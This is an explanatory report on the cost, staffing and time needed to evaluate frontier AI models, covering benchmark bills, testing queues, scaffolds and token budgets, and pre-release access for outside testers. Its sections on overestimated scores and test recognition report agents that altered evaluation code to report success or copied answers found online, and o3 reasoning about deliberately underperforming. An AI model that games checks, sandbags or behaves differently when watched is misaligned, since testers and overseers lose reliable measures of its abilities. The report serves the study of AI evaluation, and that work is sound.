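Reasoning models cost more to test because they generate so many tokens before they answer. The 2025 article *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that Artificial Analysis had spent about $5,200 testing 12 reasoning models and $2,400 testing more than 80 others. OpenAI's o1 alone cost $2,767, compared with $109 for GPT-4o. The cost also depends on the effort setting. On the Intelligence Index, Fable 5.1 scored 58 at its lowest setting, using 13.1 million output tokens that cost about $655, and 66 at its highest, using 143.7 million that cost about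 $7,185.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined token prices with benchmark results from April 2024 onwards. It found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, but the cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose because testers moved on to larger models that reason for longer.

### What testers have paid

The Decoder reported that a full run of the Intelligence Index cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8. Humanity's Last Exam, one of the index's benchmarks at the time, accounted for about $2,200 of the Fable 5 total, the most Artificial Analysis (2026) had recorded for that test.

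These totals are approximate. A week after Fable 5's release, Artificial Analysis (2026) began to include cached tokens in its cost reports, so the real bill may have been lower. It could also have been higher, because the definition of the cost to run the index leaves out repeats, and the current index repeats five of its nine benchmarks three or five times.

For newer models, Artificial Analysis mainly gives a cost per task. *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists $6.24 per task for GPT-6 Astra. This is a weighted average in which 91 long office projects count as much as 3,000 short factual questions, so multiplying it by the index's 5,156 tasks gives a total that is much too high, about $32,000. Astra produced 54.3 million output tokens, so testing it cost at least $2,700.

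The most detailed public cost figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton-led project. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks. The average run cost less than $2, but costs varied widely. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, GPT-5 cost $171 with one scaffold and Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 with another, though their scores were two percentage points apart. The researchers did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on that benchmark because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000.

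*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on a selection of HAL's benchmarks at roughly $800. The most expensive runs on the seven benchmarks in its cost table, one per benchmark, total $7,630.

HAL mostly ran each task once. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calculates that eight runs per task would have raised the total from $40,000 to about $320,000. By April 2026, HAL had stopped testing new models so that its staff could work on the reliability of its results. A model released during such a pause gets no HAL score, even if it is cheap to run.

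The costs of other academic benchmarks vary just as widely. *ScrapeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents obey the law when they collect data from websites, cost $7,815.90 for six models. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass of a visual coding benchmark can cost more than $2,200. In *Frontier3DBench* (2026), a 3D design test with 145 tasks, OpenAI's Sol scored highest and cost $1.01 per task, compared with $5.58 for OpenAI's Astra and $21.17 for Anthropic's Opus.

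| Test | What the bill covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CFAgentBench | 40 tasks, five runs each, at Opus 4.8 prices | About $57 |
| Frontier3DBench | 145 tasks, Sol | About $146 |
| Frontier3DBench | 145 tasks, Opus | About $3,070 |
| ScrapeBench | All runs, six models | $7,816 |
| PaperBench | One agent replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| Intelligence Index, June 2026 | One run, Claude Fable 5 | $9,940 |
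| HAL | Nine models, nine benchmarks | About $40,000 |

Most of these figures leave out the cost of staff and failed attempts. *Frontier3DBench* counts only the last successful attempt at each task. After an expensive set of runs, Kapoor and colleagues found that one scaffold contained examples from the benchmark, so they had to discard the results.

METR's costs are harder to state. The philosopher Toby Ord asked METR for its data, expecting to plot the cost of its benchmark for each model, but found that this wasn't simple. Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method uses 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time per model. At $2.50 an hour, the rate *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* assumes for a high-end chip, that time would cost $7,500, not counting tokens and staff.

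Such sums are small for a company but large for a university group. *FutureSim* (2026), a test of forecasting, used coding subscriptions at about $220 a month each instead of paying API prices for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6. It says the same work through the API might have cost ten times as much. Waiting for a price cut also saves money, but it delays the results further. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release, which would bring a $20,000 test down to $4,000.

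### Who pays, and whether free credits matter

Donors pay for most of METR's work. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies whose models it tests. HAL had grants from Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and Princeton, and free API credits from OpenAI. Artificial Analysis is a private firm. Gundlach and colleagues argue that high costs have pushed academics out of benchmarking and let such firms take over, and they complain that these firms make some of their data on costs and past prices hard to access.

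Free tokens would save $300,000 a year for a tester who runs the $20,000 test on fifteen models annually. A developer could withdraw them after an unwelcome report, and a tester who knows this might soften the next report. There is no documented case of this happening at METR or HAL. The threat is weaker for a well-funded group, which could buy the tokens once a model is public. Testers can't buy pre-release access, so a developer could put more pressure on METR by threatening to withhold it.

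Free credits from developers can affect which models get tested, even if testers report every score honestly. HAL's one gap was an Anthropic model, Opus 4.1, and the credits came from OpenAI. Price is enough to explain the gap, since Opus 4.1 cost twelve times as much per input token as GPT-5. But a tester with free credits from one company and a tight budget for the rest will naturally run more tests on that company's models.

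Testers can protect themselves by disclosing what they receive, as METR and HAL do, and by paying for some runs themselves. Artificial Analysis runs benchmarks from accounts it registers anonymously, according to Web Directions' summary of an interview with its founders, *Artificial Analysis*. Anonymous testing also shows whether ordinary customers get the same model as a known tester.

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that expensive benchmarks and short testing windows both result from a system in which companies give access voluntarily. This is only partly right, because a legal duty to give access would lengthen the windows but would not reduce what testers pay for tokens unless developers also had to supply them.

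### The price of harder tests

Building a test can cost more than running it. At an assumed $100 an hour, timing four people who each do a 40-hour task would cost $16,000. Twenty such tasks would cost $320,000, sixteen times the token cost of the hypothetical test.

The tester pays for the baselines once and can use them for every later model:

cost per model = cost of building / number of models tested + cost of running

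A suite that lasts for 30 models would add about $11,000 to the cost of testing each one. METR's January 2026 suite produced first horizons for only seven models before the strongest of them exceeded what it could measure. Spread over seven models, $320,000 is about $46,000 each, so rapid progress makes each result more expensive even if token prices stay the same. Using experts' estimates instead of timed attempts is far cheaper but makes the horizons less certain.

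Hacking tests can require information about unpublished security flaws, which is scarcer than expert time. Chris Canal, who heads the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios in July 2026 that someone had asked the company for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price.

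At those prices, a benchmark of twenty software flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing began. The flaws would lose their value as a test once the software's makers fixed them, but keeping them secret would leave users exposed. The figures are one executive's estimate, so they indicate only a rough scale.

One AI company told Canal not to worry, because its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save the purchase price but shift the risk to whoever owns the systems the model finds. The break-in at Hugging Face happened a week before Axios published the story.

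### The queue of models

A testing group with enough money can still run out of people. The number of teams that are busy at any time is, on average,

busy teams = models released per day × days of work per model

Measuring a model's time horizon takes METR at least one to two weeks of work. If developers released eleven models in twenty days, testing them all at that rate would keep four to eight teams busy.

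Eleven in twenty days is an assumption, but it is within the range of recent counts. Artificial Analysis's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) covers Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6, Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3, all released in July 2026. Epoch AI's list of prominent models has 16 releases between 9 June and 31 July. Artificial Analysis's log shows first tests of nine models, some of them very small, from 30 July to 10 August.

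| Count | Models per 20 days | Busy teams, one week each | Busy teams, two weeks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list, June–July | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Frontier launches, mid-July | 10 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Assumed rate | 11 | 4 | 8 |
| Artificial Analysis's log, July–August | 15 | 5 | 10.5 |

The July count includes GPT-5.6 as one launch, although OpenAI released three models under that name. A group that tested all three separately would need more teams.

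METR's website lists 25 technical staff. If each test needed three people, running eight tests at once would occupy 24 of them, leaving one for research on monitoring, risk assessments and the design of new tasks. METR was already investing heavily in hiring early in the year, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

A smaller group has to let the backlog grow or skip models. One team that needs ten days per model finishes two in twenty days, leaving nine of the eleven unfinished. If it tests them in order, it finishes the last about 110 days after it began. That is roughly 90 days after that model's release, and the developer may well have replaced it by then.

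Queues form even when a group has enough staff on average, because releases don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and every test takes one team ten days, the average wait before a test starts is

wait = 10 × b / (2 × (1 − b))

where *b* is the share of time the team is busy. A team that is busy half the time keeps models waiting five days, one that is busy 80% of the time keeps them waiting 20 days, and at 90% the wait is 45 days. Developers often release models in clusters, as in July, which makes the waits longer still. A group that wants short delays therefore has to pay for staff who are sometimes idle, which is hard to justify to donors.

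Such waits may explain part of METR's 25-day median delay for models it probably couldn't test before release, though some tests may have taken longer than two weeks.

Automated benchmarks need much less human attention per model, so the queue for them is short. Artificial Analysis still delays some tests. It tested Kimi K3 at low effort on 30 July, two weeks after the model's launch, and added scores for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium and low effort on 1 and 2 November, several days after its first score for that model.

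### Which models to skip

Testers differ in how they choose which models to test. METR puts risk assessments first but also tests some models to answer a research question or out of curiosity. Kapoor and colleagues picked nine models to cover a wide range of prices and abilities. *ScrapeBench* advises researchers building a similar test to try cheaper models first. That is sensible on a small budget, but if many groups follow the advice, the most expensive models, which are often the most capable, will have the fewest academic results.

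The case for not testing every model is that many releases change little. The investor Tunguz finds that gains of three to five points on the Intelligence Index come about once a quarter, with smaller ones in between. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, for example, scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026 and cost about 17% less per task. Someone looking for new dangers would learn little from two weeks of testing Neon. Ndzomga likewise recommends short versions of benchmarks for routine use and full runs for major jumps in ability.

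Screening every model with a short test first would shrink the queue considerably. If all eleven models got a one-day test and only three then needed ten days of further work, about two teams would be busy on average, compared with five or six if every model got the full ten days.

It is hard to tell which releases are minor, and version numbers are a poor guide. Claude Fable 5.2 sounds like a small update to Fable 5.1, yet it did far better on Epoch AI's own work. A model with downloadable weights can also matter even if it is no better than last year's best closed model, because its developer can't withdraw it if someone later finds a dangerous ability.

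A short test is therefore a better filter than a version number, but it can also miss strong models. Ndzomga's short benchmarks keep only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. They rank about 90% of pairs of agents correctly but predict actual scores much less well, especially for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds. A model far ahead of its predecessors might solve nearly all of those tasks, and that result would at least show that it needs a full test. The greater risk is that a strong model looks ordinary because the tester used the wrong settings. GPT-5.6 Sol scored well below its ability on ARC-AGI-3 until OpenAI changed two settings, and a one-day test would probably have produced only the lower score.

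## Elicitation: the time it takes to find what a model can do

GPT-5.6 Sol's first score on ARC-AGI-3 was far too low, and its developer, OpenAI, took twenty days to publish the reason. Outside testers usually know less about a new model than its developer does, and they can't tell whether a low score comes from the model or from their own setup until they have tried different settings, prompts, tools and budgets.

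### Why a first run gives a lower bound

If a model completes a task without cheating, it can do that task. If it fails, the tester has learned much less, because the model may have run out of tokens, lacked a tool or refused to start. Suppose such problems spoil a share *s* of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded:

first score = ability × (1 − s)

Of the tasks a model can do, it fails some share, *s*, in testing. A model that can do 60% of the tasks therefore scores 51% if *s* is 15%, and 36% if *s* is 40%. Elicitation reduces *s*, but the tester can't observe *s* directly and so can't know how much is left.

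The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI law, defines elicitation as work that helps to measure the full range of abilities a model can "likely" reach. The word "likely" is necessary because no tester can rule out that a better setup would reveal more. The AI Security Institute (AISI) said in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to the limit of a model's abilities. In METR's work from the same year, according to Gringras and Salahshoor, elicitation made a much larger difference on some agent tasks than the choice between model versions.

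AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the usual techniques. Testers can give the model tools, build a scaffold around it, pick the best of several answers, have several copies criticise each other, or prompt the model to break a problem into parts. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved models about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Since then, researchers have measured the effects of many of these choices one at a time, using the same model throughout.

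### The choices that move a score

Reasoning effort, which moved GPT-6 Astra's Intelligence Index score by 14 points, is the easiest choice to change, but a model may not run at the level the tester requests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes tests of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The tests used OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies hosting models. One host, Amazon Bedrock, didn't receive the correct reasoning setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels. A tester who had tried only the highest level would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

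The token budget can matter even more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how frontier models' results changed with budgets from low to very high.

| Test | Tokens per task | Effect of the larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million → 50 million | 80% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours |
| Hacking tasks, trend for the best models | 2.5 million → 50 million | 80% time horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours |
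| Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro (coding) | 1 million → 10 million | About 25% better |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | Up to 5 million | About 22% better |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | Beyond the usual budget | No further gain |

AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a strong model's horizon. No model completed AISI's simulated 20-hour network takeover with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that no model could do it.

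The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models from the previous year, AISI's trend in hacking horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold when it measures time horizons. Without the cap, models would succeed so often on its narrow hacking tasks that it couldn't calculate a horizon, and keeping the conditions fixed lets it compare old and new models. In its simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks performance would probably keep rising beyond that.

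METR got a different result on its own tasks. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that raising the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the model's time horizon. One likely reason is that METR started from a budget more than three times as large as AISI's smallest. Opus 4.5 may also be worse than later models at using a long run. AISI expects the largest gains where a model can check its own work, but this doesn't explain the difference, because models can also do that on many software tasks.

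The number of attempts matters most for abilities that a model shows only some of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated network takeover in two of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 20%, a tester who tries three times has a 51% chance of seeing no successes. With ten attempts, that chance falls to 11%. Failed attempts matter less to an attacker who can keep trying.

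Some tests instead measure reliability and give credit only if the model succeeds every time. Small faults in the tasks lower these scores more. If a fault ruins one attempt in ten at random, a model that would otherwise always succeed has only a 59% chance of passing five attempts in a row. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined a score of this kind on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the score to underestimate what the agents could do by nearly 50%.

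### How much the scaffold matters

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is the most careful of the recent scaffold experiments. It tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, reading files and reasoning over many steps. Each model attempted every question three times in each of three scaffolds. The first, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, gets the result and acts again. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. The third has the model write a complete plan before it can use any tools.

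Vats and Golev ran two Chinese models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks (*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*). Epoch AI compared scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, and METR tested whether the developers' own tools, Claude Code and Codex, outperformed METR's plainer scaffolds.

| Study | Model | Test | Difference between scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starace | Claude Opus 4.7 | GAIA, Level 2 | 28 points |
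| Starace | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GAIA, Level 2 | 22 points |
| Starace | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GAIA, Level 2 | 17 points |
| Starace | GPT-5.5 | GAIA, Level 2 | 6 points |
| Epoch AI | Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15% |
| Epoch AI | GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11% |
| Vats and Golev | Qwen 3.6 Plus, MiniMax M2.5 | Terminal-Bench Pro | 0–8 points |
| METR | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 | Time horizon | Not statistically significant |

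Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models, but the opposite happened within the Anthropic family on the harder questions, where Opus gained most from the scaffolds with explicit planning. The 28-point gap needs some caution because it leaves out runs affected by a software bug. Counting those runs as failures cuts the gap to 14 points, so an unnoticed bug would have hidden half the effect. ReAct also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may account for part of the gap. Starace ran every model with reasoning off to save money, and a model that reasons before it acts may need less help with planning.

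METR's result is consistent with the others if most of the large gaps come from scaffolds that suit a model badly, because METR compared setups that all worked reasonably well. In resampled data, Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct about half the time (50.7%), and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's own scaffold in only 14.5% of samples. In early measurements, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with METR's more elaborate Triframe, so using the same scaffold for both would probably have put one model at a disadvantage.

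The effect of a scaffold also depends on the token budget. Vats and Golev found that the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40 between scaffolds, although pass rates were similar. With a tight budget, the less efficient scaffold would run out of tokens and score lower with the same model.

Prompts now seem to matter less, at least for simple questions. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond and got average scores between 74% and 80%. With only 198 questions, chance could explain that spread. The choice of API can matter more. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API, and the Chinese company MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points on τ-Bench between its own API format and the one most testers use.

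For models with downloadable weights, Epoch AI found that the largest differences in scores came from the company hosting the model. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing, and some allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. Hosts did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new, than with the more established Qwen3. Hosts fix such bugs over time, so the first testers to publish use the model when its service is worst. Epoch AI says finding a host that reproduces known scores is one of the main reasons testing open models takes so long.

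### Running, reading and repairing

A tester finds these problems by reading transcripts, the records of everything the model wrote and did during a run. The tester runs the model on a few practice tasks, reads the failures, fixes whatever wasn't the model's fault and runs it again. In METR's comparison, the researcher looked for tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than the usual scaffold. The scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained an extra space or line break, so the researcher rescored those runs. Other changes made the software retry requests that timed out and told the model how many tokens it had left.

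AISI did this on a much larger scale in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, which covers 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking tasks by agents built on nine models. Kirgis and colleagues collected more examples from other testers, including the scoring errors in the last two rows.

| What the transcripts showed | How common it was | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refused the task | 10% of one agent's attempts | Reword the task or ask for a model without safeguards |
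| Developer's filter flagged the attempt | 30% of another agent's attempts | Ask the developer for an exemption |
| Agent declared the task unsolvable | About 30% of messages from several agents | Tell the agent to keep trying |
| Agent didn't use its tools | Two agents used a tool in under half their turns | Change the scaffold |
| Scoring bug in METR's tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 underestimated by 16% | Fix the scorer and rescore |
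| Scorer too strict on CORE-Bench | Claude Opus 4.5 underestimated by 17% | Accept a wider range of answers |

Many of AISI's transcripts were as long as a novel. Even at ten minutes each, one person would need more than six months of full-time work to skim all of them. Testers therefore use language models to scan for refusals, faults and cheating. AISI advises checking a sample of the scanner's results by hand, and having several people do so when the question requires judgment, such as whether an answer was harmful. If the scan finds many refusals, the tester may have to do more elicitation.

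It is hard to know when to stop trying to raise a model's score. Testers can plot the score against the token budget to see whether it is still rising, but they have no comparable check for scaffolds, because there is always another one to try. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two models in its original study of time horizons and did less for the rest. Unequal effort like this can make one model look better than another only because someone spent longer tuning its scaffold. Spending the same short time on every model is fairer, but it leaves all the scores too low.

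Published scores can therefore be out of date even if the model hasn't changed. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI rebuilt its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified, improved the test environments and changed the token limits. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, key models scored significantly higher when rerun, which means the earlier scores had understated what they could do.

### Scores that are too high

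Testers can also overestimate a model if it passes without doing the task. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that found the answers to hacking challenges on blogs or opened the benchmark's own dataset on Hugging Face. Coding agents looked up the official solution in a project's later history, and some changed the evaluation code so that it reported success. Since the problem was reported, Epoch AI has blocked internet access during SWE-bench Verified and deleted all of a project's history. These precautions block known tricks, but a more capable model may find new ones.

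A scanner can flag suspicious runs quickly, but it isn't reliable enough to use without someone reading the runs it flags. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 1,000 runs, and the scanner catches 90% of the cheating but also flags 5% of the honest runs. It will flag 18 cheating runs and 49 honest ones, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged runs will be honest. If all 49 honest runs had succeeded, marking the flagged runs as failures would wrongly take 4.9 points off the score.

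Reviewers also have to decide what counts as cheating. An agent that searches the web for a general method may be doing what the task allows, while one that searches for the task's answer probably isn't. Once reviewers confirm a cheat, scoring it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since the model could perhaps have done the task without cheating. To find out, the tester has to close the loophole and run the task again.

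### When a model recognises a test

A model may answer differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The Code of Practice lists this under deception and gives the example of a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. Kirgis and colleagues quote a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would be penalised, so it should deliberately answer some wrongly. In other runs, o3 considered underperforming but gave an honest answer.

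A model that deliberately underperforms can get the same zero as one that lacks the ability. A larger budget or a better scaffold may not raise its score, because it isn't failing for lack of either. The tester has to look for signs of deliberate underperformance in the model's written reasoning, which may be incomplete, or make the task look less like a test and see whether the score changes. Each check is a new experiment, and a negative result can't prove that the model was doing its best.

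Safety tests have the reverse problem. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test may behave differently with real users, so a good result can be falsely reassuring. Making tests more realistic reduces this risk but takes time. Models also don't always recognise a test when doing so would help them. GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering further help to a user who didn't exist, which METR's researcher took as a sign that the model didn't realise it was in an automated evaluation.

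### Hacking ability that testers found months later

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI and the security company Irregular, reported that tests with normal budgets had missed some of the hacking ability of models that were already public. It covered models released through November 2025, so even the newest had been out for at least three months. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually gave them. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

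Testers had a good reason for their earlier limits. Older models tended to get stuck or lose track of what they had done, so raising the budget mostly just increased the cost. That changed with the models of November 2025, but nobody could have known without paying for long runs, which had seldom been worthwhile before. An attacker could have discovered the change at little expense, since AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

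The study also helps separate better elicitation from better models. If the same model solves more tasks with a larger budget, the gain comes from elicitation, whereas a newer model's lead over an older one at the same budget comes from the model, provided that the scaffold is the same. AISI found both kinds of gain. Larger budgets helped the older models too, but the newer ones kept improving for longer. AISI used compaction to let the models keep track of long runs, and it couldn't say exactly how much its scaffold contributed.

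GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 92 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's first score. About 55 of those points came from changing the model and 37 from then changing the scaffold. The split would be different if the scaffold had been changed first, because GPT-5.6 Sol would also have scored higher with the new scaffold.

Such a calculation can go wrong if two versions of a model share a name. Starace cites Claude 3.5 Sonnet's SWE-bench Verified scores as 33% with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. But Anthropic released two versions under that name in 2024, so some of the 29-point difference may come from the later version rather than from heavier elicitation.

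### How long testers say careful work takes

Two documents from 2025 suggest that a careful evaluation can take four weeks or more. An appendix to the EU Code of Practice calls "at least 20 business days" appropriate for most test methods and serious risks. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, considers the same period often necessary for substantially new systems. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of published testing times by miclchen, includes both passages. Miclchen compiled the list with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and then spot-checked it.

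The figure of 20 business days is a rule of thumb, and some tests take much less time. METR takes one to two weeks to measure a time horizon because its tasks, software and review process already exist. A tester who has to design new experiments for a model with unfamiliar behaviour can't reuse as much. If the work begins on release day, 20 business days of testing delays the results by at least 28 calendar days.

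Testers have often had less time than this before a release. In miclchen's list, METR worked on GPT-5 for three weeks, one of the longest periods, and on Claude 3.7 Sonnet for about one week. The biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days for GPT-5.5, and AISI had three working days for Claude Opus 4.6.

Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it judged that it had too little time with the model. It received a first version on Saturday, 24 January 2026, and another the following Monday. Anthropic released the model on Thursday, 5 February, so Apollo had at most eight working days with the second version, and it has indicated that it had less time for testing than these dates suggest. Apollo expected that the further experiments it needed would take "a significant amount of time".

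This was probably the right decision. A hurried report that found nothing wrong would have looked like a fast independent result, and readers might have taken it as evidence that the model was safe. But the decision also shows that a short testing window can lead to no result.

### Whether ordinary users need any of this

Most people type a request and read the first answer, without tuning a scaffold or raising a token budget. A quick score at the default settings might therefore predict their experience better than a score obtained after four weeks of elicitation. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed 18 models on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, partly agree. They recommend testing with the scaffold people will use if the aim is to predict typical performance, and taking the best of several scaffolds if the aim is to find the maximum.

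This is a good argument for chat but a weaker one for agents, because developers do much of the elicitation for their customers. Claude Code users get a scaffold that Anthropic's engineers have worked on for a long time. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, when run in Claude Code. METR saw no such advantage on its own tasks. Where the scaffold does help, a quick run in a plain one underestimates what even a careless customer gets.

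Users also correct a model's work, which most benchmarks don't allow. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of software projects reviewed code by AI agents that had passed the benchmark's tests, and would have rejected about half of it. METR doesn't consider this a fixed limit on the agents' ability, because the agents couldn't revise their code after comments, as a human programmer would. The benchmark score is therefore too high as a measure of how often agents produce finished code on the first try, though it may be too low for users willing to send the code back once or twice.

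The argument fails for anyone worried about misuse. A hospital's security staff have to prepare for the most capable attacker, who may have better prompts, more money and more patience than a benchmark tester. AISI also points out that the price of tokens keeps falling, so a budget that only a well-funded group can afford today may be ordinary within a year or two. A score at default settings can be ready on release day and may be enough for most customers, but it takes weeks to find out what a determined attacker could do with the same model.

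## Ways to shorten the delay or estimate across it

Testers who need weeks can still publish soon after a release if they start before it. When they can't start early, outsiders can estimate the missing result from benchmark scores that are already public.

### Starting before the release

Some developers use a model's system card, the safety report published with it, to state how long outsiders had access to the model. miclchen's list of these access periods quotes system cards and METR's reports.

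| Model | Release | Tester | Documented time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
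| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | About 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Early access can let testers produce results before a model is released. METR received a first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 28 days before release, and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, leaving six days for the report. It received a first version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November and had preliminary findings ten days later, five days before release.

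A tester who gets six days with a model, as with o1-preview, has less than the one to two weeks METR needs to measure a time horizon. In the invented example at the start of this report, setup took two days, the runs took three, and elicitation and checking took nine. With six days, the tester would have only one day for elicitation and checking. The result would come out on time, but the tester would have skipped most of the work that makes a low score believable.

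Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they sometimes got days to test a model when they used to get weeks. AISI's entries in the list support this, since it had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with its successor ten weeks later. But METR's testing windows grew between 2024 and 2025, and it had ten working days with Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026. METR also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release that July. For many models, developers don't disclose how long testers had, so the typical window is unknown.

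### What early access costs

Early testers often get an unfinished model. METR tested a version of GPT-4.5 saved partway through development, and AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference in general ability between an early version and the released model may be small. The best available ECI score has risen by about 12.5 points a year, so a model that improved at that rate in its last four weeks would gain about one point, less than the index's usual margin of error. Refusals and other safety behaviour can change much more in that time, because developers often adjust safeguards late.

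A longer testing window makes this problem worse unless the developer also postpones the release. If testers start four weeks before a fixed launch date, they either test a version that will be four weeks old at launch or repeat part of the work on the final version.

Developers can also have material removed from the report. For GPT-5, METR cut details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. Sato, who worked on the evaluation, listed these cuts in an online discussion and wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions.

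Secrecy limits who can help test an unreleased model. METR shares what it knows about the model only with the researchers directly involved, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026). If those researchers get an odd result, a colleague who has seen the same result in another model may never hear about it.

The developer decides which testers get access. Microsoft's AI Red Team spent several weeks attacking GPT-5, in one of the longer efforts to test it. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so the team's results aren't independent in the way METR's are.

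### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR has "employee-like access", and SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also work as evaluators. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so outsiders should see the evidence and report their conclusions.

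EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's six-person team has Anthropic equipment and desks. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, but it can require the team to remove certain sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. The other three will assess different subjects under different terms.

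| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | Duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models undermine efforts to control them | Four months, six people | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
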